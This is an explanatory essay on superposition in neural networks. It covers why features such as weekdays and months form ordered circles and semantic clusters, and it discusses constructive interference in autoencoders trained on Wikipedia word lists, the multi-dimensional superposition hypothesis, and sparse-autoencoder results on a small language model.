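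Mendel proposed testing whether someone fully understands an activation space by asking whether another person could build an equally functional one from their explanation alone. Someone who accepts the superposition account would provide a list of features, describing each one and the inputs on which it is active. The other person could then assign the features to any set of nearly perpendicular directions. Mendel argued that this copy would fail because the positions of the features also carry information, and he cited the ordered circles, the UMAP plots and feature splitting as evidence. Providing the entire matrix of directions would not count as an explanation, because nobody understands what it contains.

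The post and the replies to it contain three versions of the account, which make different predictions about the weekdays:

| Version | Claim about the directions | Prediction for the weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Any set will do | One nearly perpendicular set is as good as another | Seven directions with little overlap |
| Total interference | Only the total interference that each feature receives matters | A ring is possible, but every order is equally likely |
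| Correlations included | The relations between particular features matter too | Depends on how the weekdays are related |

There is broad evidence against the claim that any set would work. In Gemma, features that are active in the same documents tend to have similar directions, and in raw embeddings, scales overlap more when their meanings are closer.

One commenter thought this claim was too crude to represent the superposition hypothesis and suggested a version based on total interference. In that version, only the total interference a feature receives matters, not which features it comes from or how much each contributes. Feature dimensionality is such a measure, because it depends only on a feature's length and its total squared overlap with the others. In a regular heptagon, each direction has a total squared overlap of 2.5 with the other six, however the days are arranged around the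 corners. The calendar order of the weekdays is therefore direct evidence against this version, which the commenter judged to be "pretty well falsified". The published rings consist of activations, but another commenter ran PCA on the directions of GPT-2's weekday entries and found them in the right order too, though the pattern was less clear.

Mendel mentioned the version that includes correlations only in passing, as a view a more sophisticated proponent might hold. Adam Scherlis, who led the 2022 work on capacity, objected in a review of the post that this concedes the whole argument. He argued that anyone who knew every correlation would know nearly everything about the directions, including whatever is interesting in their arrangement.

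He is right if "correlations" means the overlaps between directions. These overlaps are the entries of the Gram matrix, which determines the whole arrangement, so an account that takes them as given does not explain the arrangement. But "correlations" can also mean how often features occur together in text, which the covariance matrix records. Researchers can measure this without looking at a model, so they can test a theory that derives the Gram matrix from it. Neither the clusters nor the circles refute such a theory.

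The 2022 paper does not explain why a model would arrange the months in a ring. Its experiments with pairs of correlated features suggested that such features become perpendicular when there is room, which would predict well-separated months in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A ring would require some further reason, such as interference that helps a feature's readout.

### Were polytopes ever a forecast for language models?

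Defenders of the standard account can reply that nobody claimed language models would contain polytopes. Elhage and colleagues treated the detailed shapes as tentative and expected superposition in real networks to involve features that differ and depend on one another. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the geometric bounds limit the possible arrangements but do not predict which one training produces. On this defence, the ordered circles refute only the assumption that features are independent and interchangeable, which was never true of text. Mendel's title similarly places the geometry outside the superposition hypothesis. Scherlis goes further and calls the geometry incompatible with the hypothesis.

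The defence works for the order of the circles. The relabelling argument applies only to interchangeable features, so a model trained on text can have ordered circles without contradicting anything that Elhage and colleagues proved or observed. But this also means that the account does not predict where any particular feature of a language model should be.

The clusters are harder to reconcile with the account, because they are evidence against its mechanism as well as its assumption of independence. If overlap is harmful and the geometry keeps it small, separating features that are often active together should reduce interference most, since they interfere with each other most often. In Gemma, these features are closer together than others. Researchers also applied the simpler picture to real models. Bricken and colleagues began with evenly spread directions, and Engels and colleagues paraphrase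 the original hypothesis as the claim that activations are sums of many sparse features along nearly perpendicular directions.

### Subspaces in place of lines

Engels and colleagues keep most of that hypothesis but replace its lines with subspaces. In their multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, the activation is

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers that forms an irreducible feature, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the subspace in which the model writes it. Any vector of length 1 in one subspace must have a dot product of at most δ, in absolute value, with any such vector in another. The weekdays would then be a single feature with two coordinates. The large cosines between days no longer need an excuse, because they occur inside one plane, where the hypothesis sets no limit on overlap.

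Subspaces need more room than lines, so Engels and colleagues worked out how many would fit. They start with nearly perpendicular lines, whose possible number grows exponentially with the width m, and bundle them into groups of D. If the lines overlap by at most δ, the resulting subspaces overlap by at most δD/(1 − δD). Planes built from lines with overlaps of up to 0.01, for example, overlap by at most about 0.02. For a given limit δ, this construction guarantees roughly

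(1/D) · exp(Cmδ²/D²)

subspaces, where C is a constant. The number still grows exponentially with the width, but for planes the exponent is only a quarter of what it is for lines. The upper limit that they prove is exponentially larger, so the true cost of an extra dimension remains unknown. If the guaranteed number is close to the truth, they note, a model has a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

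The hypothesis describes the circles well but does not explain their order. If Monday and Thursday traded places within the plane, the subspaces and the angles between them would stay the same, so a model with the weekdays in a scrambled order would satisfy the hypothesis just as well. The hypothesis also does not explain why the weekdays share a plane, when the model could have used a one-hot code with seven separate directions.

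The hypothesis allows any nearly perpendicular arrangement of subspaces, as the simplest version of the standard account does for lines. It therefore doesn't explain the lobes in Gemma, because these involve thousands of features on many subjects. The search for circles was also a weak test of the separation between subspaces. In its simplest form, the method puts any two dictionary entries whose cosine exceeds a threshold into the same cluster, so entries in different clusters have smaller cosines by construction. Engels and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say it is unclear whether their hypothesis best describes what models do.

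Mendel gave substantial probability to a theory that would replace superposition instead of extending it. One possibility is a space in which the distance between two sentences always matches the difference in their meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. An SAE trained on this space might well find a "blue" direction and a "boat" direction, even though the space was not built from either. Related concepts would be neighbours by definition, and Tuesday would lie between Monday and Wednesday if its meaning did. But such a theory would be assuming the order, and it would still have to explain how training on text produces these distances.

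## How correlated features can help reconstruct one another

When features in the toy model's pentagon tend to occur together, the model reconstructs them more accurately if they are neighbours. Suppose the five directions have length 1, the bias is −0.309, and two features are active with value 1. If they are neighbours, each has a readout of 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1, where the terms come from the feature itself, the other active feature and the bias. If they are not neighbours, the sum for each is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into 0. The absent feature between them receives 0.309 from both, so its readout after the bias is 0.309 instead of 0.

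| Active features | Their readouts | Largest readout of an absent feature | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.691 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Two neighbours | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two that are not neighbours | 0 and 0 | 0.309 | 2.10 |

Two neighbours are reconstructed better when both are active than when only one is, because their overlap restores what the bias removes. The exact match depends on the length of the directions. With the longer directions that suit features occurring one at a time (squared length 1.447, bias −0.447), two active neighbours would each have a readout of 1.447 instead of 1. With either length, two active non-neighbours would both have a readout of zero. So if "December" and "Christmas" were two of the five features and often appeared in the same text, the loss would be lower with the two side by side, and swapping labels could change the loss.

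Prieto and colleagues, who presented their theory at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, argue that overlap between the directions of correlated features can be useful in itself. They call this constructive interference. Work on superposition usually treats overlap as harmful. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for example, describes a positive dot product between two directions as interference that does more harm the larger it is. Elhage and colleagues did see correlated features end up side by side, but only when there was no room for them to be perpendicular.

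A short calculation shows when interference can help. The interference on feature i is the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ over the other features, so its covariance with the feature's own value is

Cov(interferenceᵢ, fᵢ) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ)

If the features are independent, this is zero for every geometry. The interference then contains no information about feature i and can only act as noise. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) studied this case in large toy networks with independent, interchangeable features. The interference on each feature was close to Gaussian noise, and the loss depended only on the sum of a feature's overlaps and the sum of their squares, so it made no difference which features overlapped.

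If the features are correlated, the covariance is positive whenever the overlaps have the same signs as the correlations. A negative overlap can therefore also help when two features tend to exclude each other, because the absence of one is evidence for the other.

### Linear and nonlinear superposition

When interference helps, a decoder may not need a ReLU to remove it. Prieto and colleagues therefore divide features in superposition by the decoder they need. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it with R² ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. It is in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can reach that accuracy.

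Whether superposition is linear or nonlinear depends on the data as well as the directions. If two features are rare and independent, the antipodal pair h = f₁ − f₂ is in nonlinear superposition, because only the ReLU decoder recovers them well. But if every text has exactly one of the two features, such as "in French" and "not in French", then h is always 1 or −1. The linear decoder (1 + h)/2 then recovers the first feature exactly, so the same two directions are in linear superposition.

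### The best linear autoencoder

The theory starts from a version of the toy network that has no ReLU and reconstructs the features as WᵀWf + b. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows that including a bias has the same effect as subtracting each feature's average from the data, so it is simpler to work with the centred values gᵢ = fᵢ − (average of fᵢ).

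The Eckart–Young theorem on matrix approximation then implies that the best choice of P = WᵀW is the orthogonal projector onto the m principal components with the largest variance. This projector leaves any vector in the subspace spanned by those components unchanged and removes whatever is perpendicular to it. WᵀW is also the Gram matrix, so Pᵢᵢ is the squared length of wᵢ and Pᵢⱼ is the dot product of wᵢ and wⱼ. The covariance matrix of the data therefore determines the arrangement of directions in a linear autoencoder up to rotation and reflection, unless the last component kept has the same variance as the first one dropped.

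The reconstruction of feature i is

ĝᵢ = Pᵢᵢ gᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ gⱼ

If the covariance matrix has rank m or less, all the centred data lie in the subspace that the projector keeps, so ĝᵢ = gᵢ. Subtracting the feature's own contribution leaves

interferenceᵢ = (1 − Pᵢᵢ) gᵢ

The interference is then a fixed fraction of the signal and always has the same sign. Because the feature's direction is short, it reconstructs only part of the feature's value, and the interference adds exactly the rest. When a feature is absent, the bias cancels the interference from the other features, so there are no false positives.

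When the rank is higher than m, the formula becomes (1 − Pᵢᵢ) gᵢ − rᵢ, where rᵢ is the part of gᵢ that lies in the discarded components. The average of rᵢ², summed over all features, equals the total variance of those components. The more the variance is concentrated in a few components, the closer the interference is to a copy of the signal. A ReLU with a negative bias can then suppress some of the remaining false positives, so Prieto and colleagues expect the two mechanisms to work together on real data.

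The derivation assumes that the network uses the same matrix to encode and decode. Kunin and colleagues show that with two separate matrices, the encoder can apply any invertible linear map to its output and the decoder can undo it, leaving the loss unchanged. Such a map could stretch a ring of directions into an ellipse or change the angle between two clusters, though it would preserve the order around the ring. A penalty on the squared weights of both matrices removes this freedom. Kunin and colleagues prove that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder wherever the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. Their proof covers only linear networks, and Prieto and colleagues leave autoencoders with separate matrices to future work.

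### Twelve months in two dimensions

Suppose each month has a feature whose value measures how strongly a text relates to that month, and that these values follow a wave around the year. In a text about January, the values after subtracting each feature's mean are 1 for January, 0.87 for February and December, 0.5 for March and November, and so on down to −1 for July. Other texts have the same wave, shifted to a different time of year. All these waves are combinations of one cosine and one sine, so the covariance matrix has rank 2, and two dimensions are enough to represent all twelve features.

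The projector onto these two components has the entries

Pⱼₖ = (1/6) cos(30° × (j − k))

This is the Gram matrix of twelve directions spaced evenly around a circle in calendar order. Each has a squared length of 1/6, so a month supplies only one sixth of its own readout and interference supplies the other five sixths. For the text centred on January, the readout of January adds up as follows:

| Month | Centred value | Overlap with January | Contribution |
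|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| February and December | 0.87 | 0.144 | 2 × 0.125 |
| March and November | 0.5 | 0.083 | 2 × 0.042 |
| April and October | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| May and September | −0.5 | −0.083 | 2 × 0.042 |
| June and August | −0.87 | −0.144 | 2 × 0.125 |
| July | −1 | −0.167 | 0.167 |
| Total | | | 1 |

No contribution is negative. July contributes as much as January itself, because its value is far below average and its direction is opposite January's.

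The order of the features around the circle matters here, unlike in a toy network with independent features. If January and July swapped directions, the readout of January for this text would be −1/3 instead of 1.

### Topics in three dimensions

The same projector produces clusters when the covariance matrix consists of blocks. Suppose twelve words belong to three topics of four words each. Each word has variance v, words in the same topic have a correlation of 0.5, and words in different topics are uncorrelated. The three largest principal components are the topic totals, each with variance 2.5v. The other nine are differences between words in the same topic, each with variance 0.5v.

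With three dimensions, the autoencoder keeps the topic totals. Pᵢⱼ is 1/4 if words i and j belong to the same topic and 0 otherwise. The four words in a topic therefore have identical directions of length 1/2, perpendicular to those of the other topics. Each word's readout is the average of the four centred values in its topic, so three quarters of the weight is on the other words.

This arrangement minimises the error for a linear network with three dimensions, but R² is only 0.625, and a word that is missing from a text on its topic has the same readout as the words that are present. The directions show which topic a word belongs to but cannot distinguish it from the other three words in that topic. A tight cluster can therefore be a sign that the network represents its members poorly.

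Extra dimensions separate the words. If the topics split the dimensions evenly, the average cosine between words in the same topic falls from 1 with three dimensions to 1/3 with six, 1/9 with nine and 0 with twelve. Words in the same topic therefore stay close together but distinguishable only with an intermediate number of dimensions.

### An experiment with artificial months

The months and topics above were designed for a linear network. To find out whether a network with a ReLU would use the same solution, Prieto and colleagues generated artificial texts, each a list of twelve yes-or-no values for the months:

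1. They choose a month and convert it to an angle θ on the circle, with a small random shift (a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees).
2. For each month k, they compute the log-odds βcos(θ − 30°k) + b. By default, β is 5 and b is −2.
3. They convert the log-odds to a probability and decide independently for each month whether it is present.

A text centred on January has a 95% chance of containing January, 91% for February and for December, 62% for March and for November, 12% for April and for October, and about 1% or less for each of the others. With the default settings, texts contain 4.3 of the twelve months on average, so each month is present in 36% of texts. The two largest components contain about 65% of the variance, and most of the rest is random variation in individual months, which no other month can help to predict. Prieto and colleagues describe the data as extremely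 sparse with a rank-2 correlation structure, which fits the default settings only roughly.

They trained one autoencoder with a ReLU and one without, for every number of dimensions from 2 to 12. The linear networks learned the projector, as the theory requires. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU networks learned nearly the same circular arrangement. From six to ten dimensions, they placed the months in antipodal pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. As the number of dimensions approached twelve, the directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

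Comparing the errors of the two solutions explains the switch. With m dimensions, antipodal pairs can represent 2m months, and the network can do no better than to guess the average for the rest. A pair fails only when both of its months are present. Months half a year apart, such as January and July, occur together in only about 0.5% of these texts. The table gives the squared error for all twelve months together, whose total variance is 2.75:

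| Dimensions | Linear projector | Antipodal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Adding a ReLU to the projector can only reduce its error, since no true value is negative. The crossover should therefore come at about five or six dimensions, which agrees with the trained networks. Six dimensions have room for every month, and the pairs then have almost no error.

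The antipodal pairs also depend on correlations. If months this frequent were independent, January and July would occur together in 13% of texts, and guessing the average for one month in each pair would give a lower error than pairing them. Pairing keeps the error low because the two months rarely occur together, and Prieto and colleagues describe them as anticorrelated. The data determine which months are opposite each other, as they did in Elhage and colleagues' experiments with anticorrelated features.

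With two dimensions, the linear projector's R² is only about 0.65, so the months are in linear superposition only if the tolerance ε is at least 0.35. Prieto and colleagues present the circles at small m as examples of linear superposition in a nonlinear network. The Gram matrices support this as a description of the geometry, but a linear decoder recovers the months only roughly when m is that small.

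They repeated the experiment with two other shapes. One was a figure of eight, traced by the points (sin θ, sin 2θ). The other was a sphere, on which they chose points at random and spread the features almost evenly. For both shapes, the linear and ReLU networks had similar Gram matrices when the networks had two or three dimensions, and different ones when they had more. With eight dimensions, for example, the ReLU networks had a sparse pattern of overlaps, which indicates nonlinear superposition. When dimensions are scarce, autoencoders therefore reproduce the main pattern of correlations in the data, whether or not that pattern is a circle.

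### When weight decay favours constructive interference

In these experiments, antipodal pairs replaced the circle once there were enough dimensions for them. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay can favour the shared solution even then, because that solution requires smaller weights. If a network relies on a ReLU to filter interference, each of its d features needs a direction of about length 1, so the squared lengths add up to about d. In the projector solution, they add up to the sum of the diagonal entries of P, which is m. For example, the total for twelve months on a circle is 2.

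If anything, d is too low for the filtering solution. Cowsik and colleagues trained a network with 512 independent features, each active 4.5% of the time. The multiplier from each feature to its own readout was about 1.29. In a network with tied weights, this multiplier is the squared length of the feature's direction. The biases were about −0.18, and the larger multiplier makes up for what they subtract.

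But a smaller norm is not enough to make the projector better, because the two solutions have different errors. In the experiments of Cowsik and colleagues, the ReLU network had a much lower error than the best linear network unless there were nearly as many dimensions as features. Suppose training minimises the squared error plus λ times the total squared length of the directions. If E_P is the error of the projector and E_F that of the filtering solution, the projector has the lower penalised loss when

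λ > (E_P − E_F) / (d − m)

The projector discards d − m components, and E_P is their total variance. Discarding a component reduces the squared length by one unit but adds that component's variance to E_P. If the features are strongly correlated, the discarded components have little variance, and mild weight decay is enough to make the projector the better solution. If the features are independent and equally common, each discarded component adds the full variance of a feature.

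For the artificial months in six dimensions, the threshold is (0.47 − 0.06)/6, or about 0.07, compared with a variance of 0.23 for a single month. In two dimensions, the projector is better even without weight decay, because it has lower error and a smaller norm. The 0.07 threshold is rough, because a penalty would shorten the directions in both solutions and a ReLU would reduce the projector's error. The threshold applies to a penalty in the loss function. Optimisers such as AdamW apply weight decay separately, so their weight decay settings are not on the same scale.

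Weight decay can also make the common pattern more visible even when it is too weak to change which solution is favoured. Without a penalty, the projector gives equal weight to every component it keeps. Kunin and colleagues show that with a penalty, a linear autoencoder multiplies each component by 1 − λ/(2σ²), where σ² is the component's variance, and discards it if σ² is below λ/2. (They penalise the encoder and decoder separately, so their formula has λ in place of λ/2.) At λ = 0.07, the two components that form the circle of months keep 96% of their weight, while the weakest of the six keeps 60%. The circle therefore accounts for a larger share of the Gram matrix than it would without the penalty.

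Weight decay does not create clusters or circles when features are uncorrelated. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the toy model, with 10 to 100 dimensions, on 1,000 independent features of very different frequencies. With strong weight decay, the model represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions. It gave the most frequent features directions of about length 1 and shrank the directions of the others almost to zero.

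Here weight decay removed features instead of making them share directions, which is close to what the projector would do with these data. When features are independent, each principal component is a single feature, and the most frequent features have the most variance. The projector therefore keeps the m most frequent features and drops the rest, so its diagonal has m ones and d − m zeros, and no features overlap. Weight decay pushes the network towards the projector whether or not the features are correlated, but the projector has constructive interference only when they are.

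Liu and colleagues also studied four families of open language models and concluded that the models are in strong superposition, in which every feature has a direction and the squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/m. This result is consistent with constructive interference, because a projector with equal diagonal entries also has an average squared cosine of 1/m. In the example with three topics and three dimensions, each word has a squared cosine of 1 with the four words in its own topic, counting itself, and 0 with the other eight, so the average is 1/3. The average over all pairs can therefore be the same whether overlaps are spread thinly across the vocabulary or concentrated among related words.

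## Clusters and circles in autoencoders trained on real text

Researchers choose the correlations between artificial months, so Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on Wikipedia articles to test whether the correlations in ordinary text are strong enough to produce clusters and circles. They call this setting Bag-of-Words Superposition.

### Wikipedia as lists of words

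The text was WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million words from Wikipedia. The researchers prepared it in four steps:

1. They split the text into about 1.8 million records, each a line or a paragraph.
2. They took the 10,000 most frequent words as the vocabulary, leaving out prepositions and other very common words.
3. For every run of 20 consecutive records, they made a list of 10,000 numbers, with a 1 for each vocabulary word that appears anywhere in the run and a 0 for every other word.
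4. They used 1,621,198 of these lists for training and 180,133 for validation.

Each vocabulary word is a feature, and its column in the matrix W is its direction. The features are known without using an SAE, so an SAE cannot have created the clusters. The correlations come from real text, and the vocabulary includes words such as "sun", "code" and "January", for which SAEs often find features in language models.

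A run of 20 records is over 1,000 words long on average, so many features are active at once. Suppose a run contains 200 of the vocabulary words. If the directions had length 1 and pointed at random, the interference on each word would have a standard deviation of √(200/m), which is 1 with 200 dimensions and 0.5 with 800. The signal from a word that is present would be 1. A bias strong enough to remove that much interference would also remove most of the signal, so a network this narrow must either fail to reconstruct many words or use the correlations between them.

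A new run starts at every record, so each run shares 19 records with the one before. If the researchers chose the validation lists at random, almost every one has a near-copy in the training data. The validation scores would then be a poor measure of how well the network handles articles it has never seen, but this would not affect the arrangement of the directions.

### Clusters at 200 and 800 dimensions

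With 200 dimensions, a UMAP plot of the word directions shows distinct clusters for verbs, proper names, sports and other categories. The science cluster contains smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. With 800 dimensions the clusters are weaker, but adding weight decay restores them. In a comparison of many sizes, the clusters also persist over a wider range with weight decay than without it.

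Both results fit the theory. As in the earlier example of three topics, related words move apart when dimensions are added, and weight decay should slow this separation.

The evidence for the clusters is mostly visual. Prieto and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the 4,000 most frequent words into categories, corrected the result by hand and coloured the plots by category. UMAP positioned the points without using the categories, so islands of a single colour show that neighbouring directions belong to words with related meanings. The researchers also found clusters with two other plotting methods, t-SNE and PaCMAP. Since the true directions are available, comparing the average cosine similarity within and between categories would measure the weakening more reliably than these plots.

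### Months and Roman numerals

In the Wikipedia lists, January appears with February and December more often than with August. When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the data entries for the twelve months, the first two components showed a circle in calendar order. PCA showed the same circle for the month directions in a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions. The order is therefore present in the text before any network represents it. As in Mistral, the months also rise and fall along a third component, so the circle is not flat.

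A linear autoencoder has to reproduce the main correlations in the data, but a ReLU autoencoder could filter out interference instead. Finding the circle in a ReLU autoencoder is therefore evidence that it also uses the correlations.

Such a circle does not indicate how strongly the directions overlap, as the earlier example of nearly perpendicular months showed. To measure the overlap within a group of words, Prieto and colleagues squared the dot products between different words, added them up and took the square root. The result is zero only if all the directions are perpendicular.

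At one number of dimensions, the features for the months and for the first ten Roman numerals were both arranged in order. With more dimensions, the months became almost perpendicular to one another, while the numerals still formed an ordered shape.

The researchers attribute the difference to frequency. A word that appears in 30% of the lists has a variance of 0.21, while one that appears in 1% has a variance of about 0.01. Failing to distinguish the common word from its neighbours can therefore add about twenty times as much error, so the network gains more by giving it a separate direction. A group's frequency thus affects how soon it loses the shape determined by correlation.

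### "Christmas", "Beatles" and the words around them

The circle and the clusters show that the representations of related words overlap, but not that the overlap improves reconstruction. Prieto and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing how well the network reconstructs a word in real passages and when it is the only word in the input. If interference only did harm, the network would reconstruct each word best when it appeared alone.

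The autoencoder reconstructs "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members much better in context. Their R² is above 0.5 on the validation lists but close to zero when each word appears alone. In 81% of the validation lists that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reconstruction.

"Christmas" is frequent enough to have a longer direction. When it appears alone, its readout is 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1, and words such as "December" and "Day" contribute much of the rest. Context also improves the reconstruction of "Christmas" in 81% of cases. It improves the reconstruction of "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every case, with contributions from "barometric" and "inHg".

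The ReLU is still needed because a passage about winter holidays may contain many words that raise the readout for "Christmas" without containing "Christmas" itself. The negative bias and the ReLU then keep that readout at or near zero. A passage that mentions all twelve months adds little interference, because the months' directions are spread around the circle and their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

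A list with a single word is unlike anything in the training data, which weakens the test. Suppose an ordinary passage, whatever its subject, adds 0.5 to the readout of a certain word. Training would then set a bias near −0.5 to compensate, and the readout would be too low when the word appears alone. Adding any passage, related or not, would correct this. Putting "Beatles" into unrelated articles would be a better comparison. The researchers partly answer this objection by splitting the readout into contributions from individual words, which shows that the related words supply positive evidence for the target.

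Relying on context also makes the network worse at reconstructing "Christmas" in unusual surroundings, where it hardly reconstructs "mbar" at all. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites the overlap of "Christmas" and "December" as an aid to decoding but points out that a model may also need to represent "Christmas in July", where "Christmas" appears with a different month and without the words that usually accompany it. Poor performance on such rare combinations may be an acceptable trade-off for a network trained only to minimise average error, but a language model that has to handle them correctly needs some way to limit the influence of context.

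### Does linear decoding prove constructive interference?

Prieto and colleagues also tested which words a linear decoder could recover. For the months, it reached an R² of 0.98, and no two months had exactly perpendicular directions. By their definition, the months are therefore in linear superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5, they counted 522 words, the most frequent ones, in linear superposition and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition. The other 5,405 words, more than half the vocabulary, presumably missed the threshold with both decoders.

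These results do not prove that the 522 words benefit from interference. A common word can be linearly decodable because it has nearly a whole dimension to itself. Such a word would still meet the definition, which requires only a nonzero dot product with one other direction, because trained weights almost never produce a dot product of exactly zero.

Shi and colleagues define packing degree as the number of recoverable features divided by the number of dimensions. For perpendicular directions, it cannot exceed 1. The 800-dimensional network has a packing degree of at least 4,595/800, or 5.7, with the ReLU decoder. With a linear decoder, the figure is 522/800, or 0.65, so each linearly decodable word could have its own dimension.

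The number of linearly decodable words would not be surprising even if the words were uncorrelated. For uncorrelated features, the R² values of the best linear decoder add up to at most the number of dimensions:

R²₁ + R²₂ + … + R²_d ≤ m

With 800 dimensions, up to 1,600 uncorrelated words could therefore reach a linear score of 0.5. If features are correlated, their scores can sum to more than the number of dimensions, m. The scores of the rank-2 months in the earlier example sum to 12 in two dimensions. Adding up the scores of all 10,000 words would be a more useful test than counting the words above a threshold, because only correlations could produce a total over 800.

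The score of 0.98 for the months suggests that context plays only a small part in their reconstruction. The other words in a passage cannot identify the months it mentions that accurately, so the network must store most of that information separately for each month. The artificial months, which relied heavily on one another in two dimensions, scored far lower.

A word can also benefit from interference without being linearly decodable. "Beatles" depends heavily on context, but it is probably among the 4,073 nonlinear words because it is too rare to have nearly its own dimension. Whether a decoder needs a ReLU is a separate question from whether other words contribute useful evidence. Comparing words in and out of context addresses the second question more directly, so it provides the better evidence for constructive interference.

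### Clusters of poorly reconstructed words

When Prieto and colleagues plotted only the words with an R² below 0.3, they still found semantic clusters. Their explanation is that the network learns the main patterns of co-occurrence first and places less common words along directions that many related words share. A rare chemistry term can then be close to other chemistry terms even though the network's output does not show whether that particular term was in the passage.

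These words do not meet the recovery condition for superposition, unless the tolerance is loose enough to allow losing 70% of the variance. Their clusters result from lossy compression, so it is misleading to attribute every cluster to superposition, linear or otherwise. The network with 200 dimensions has some of the clearest clusters, and it reconstructs many of the words in them only partially.

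The plots also don't show how strongly the network represents each word, because Prieto and colleagues had UMAP compare directions by their cosine, which ignores length. A word with a very short direction contributes almost nothing to the activation, but it is as prominent in the plot as a well-represented word at the same angle.

A group of related directions in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell the members apart. A researcher would also need to measure how accurately each member can be read. Shi and colleagues add that a method designed to find a separate direction for each property might treat merged directions as a failure, although merging could be the best use of limited space.

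### Longer passages, other text and a transformer

Prieto and colleagues expected longer passages to strengthen constructive interference, because related words have more chances to appear together. As they increased the number of records in each list, fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder reproduced more of the variation in the ReLU autoencoder's output. This second measure compares the decoder with the autoencoder, not with the original words, so it can be high even where both are wrong.

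Longer passages also contain more words, so some of the effect could come from reduced sparsity alone. In the original toy models, even independent features led to more linear solutions when they were active more often. Shuffling each word's ones and zeros across passages would separate the two explanations, because it keeps every word's frequency but removes the correlations. If longer passages still made the network more linear after shuffling, that part of the effect would not be due to constructive interference.

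The main patterns do not depend on Wikipedia. The researchers repeated the experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with the same vocabulary size and separate runs of ten records. They again found semantic clusters, and an ordered circle in both the data and the learned directions. (Their description says that the circle consists of months, while the caption to the plots says days of the week.)

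They also trained a two-layer transformer on WikiText-103 to indicate, at every position, which of 16,000 vocabulary words had appeared in the text so far. They used weight decay and gave the model 768 dimensions, about one for every 21 words. The word vectors formed semantic clusters, and those for the months formed an ordered circle.

This shows that the patterns can appear in a network with attention and several nonlinear steps, and is evidence that the mechanism works in a different architecture. It is much weaker evidence that next-word prediction would produce the mechanism, because the transformer's task was still to remember a set of words.

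### Consequences for the linear representation hypothesis

In Bag-of-Words Superposition, each month is a yes-or-no feature with one direction, and the activation is exactly the sum of the directions of the words present. The linear representation hypothesis therefore holds by construction, yet the months form a circle. Prieto and colleagues conclude that such circles need not contradict the hypothesis, whether it means that every feature is one-dimensional or only that features combine by addition.

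Engels and colleagues interpreted the rings of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral as single features with two coordinates. The autoencoder shows that twelve separate features can produce the same kind of plot. This is a good reply to anyone who treats such circles as counterexamples in themselves, as the survey by Lee and colleagues does. But it does not show that separate features produce the rings in GPT-2 and Mistral, where nobody knows the true features.

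The claim also covers only circles that reflect words occurring together. Prieto and colleagues allow that value-coding features may be an exception to the hypothesis, since doubling a cosine does not give a more intense version of the same feature. They also suggest that one representation might combine both kinds of feature. A city, for example, might have its own direction as well as components for its coordinates.

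### How far the results carry over to language models

Language models differ from these autoencoders in ways that matter for the mechanism. The autoencoder's loss gives equal weight to reconstructing every word in the passage. A language model needs to retain earlier words only as far as they help with prediction, and it must also represent grammar, word order and meanings that no single word expresses. Prieto and colleagues describe their setting as intentionally simple, and they do not yet have a full mathematical account of when networks use interference constructively and when they filter it out.

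Constructive interference also requires several features to be active at the same time. A list built from 20 records can contain January, February and December together, but Engels and colleagues found their rings in activations at individual tokens, and a token names only one month. The autoencoder's explanation, that co-occurrence puts the months in order, therefore applies directly only if the model also represents other months at that token, either from the surrounding text or as related possibilities.

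In the autoencoders, months were common enough to become nearly perpendicular, while rarer groups still had an ordered shape. Yet months and weekdays form clear rings in Mistral, which has far more dimensions. The autoencoder results do not explain this difference. A language model may have far more features to fit into its dimensions than the 10,000 in the autoencoder, and weight decay may preserve the shared structure.

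Costa and Tolooshams have come closest to testing the idea on a real language model. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained SAEs on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each dictionary had 16,384 directions, with 40 active at a time. For every pair of directions they computed

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × (average of fᵢfⱼ)

where f is the value that the SAE assigns to a feature. This effective interference is large only if two directions overlap and their features are often or strongly active together. When it is positive, the two contributions to the reconstruction reinforce each other.

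The result depended on the design of the SAE. In the most constrained version, the encoder and decoder shared directions of length 1 and the encoder had no bias. Features that were often and strongly active together had nearly perpendicular directions in this version. When the researchers added a bias, let the encoder's vectors vary in length or gave the encoder its own directions, more of these pairs had positive overlaps. In the versions with separate encoder directions, interactions between features, counting positive and negative ones alike, made up about 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length, and the positive interactions outweighed the negative.

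Costa and Tolooshams see a parallel with the effect of weight decay in the autoencoders. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which relaxes the pressure that keeps co-active directions perpendicular, and a more flexible encoder relaxes the same pressure. But Costa and Tolooshams use "constructive" in a different sense. A positive interaction makes the reconstruction longer, which can increase or reduce its error.

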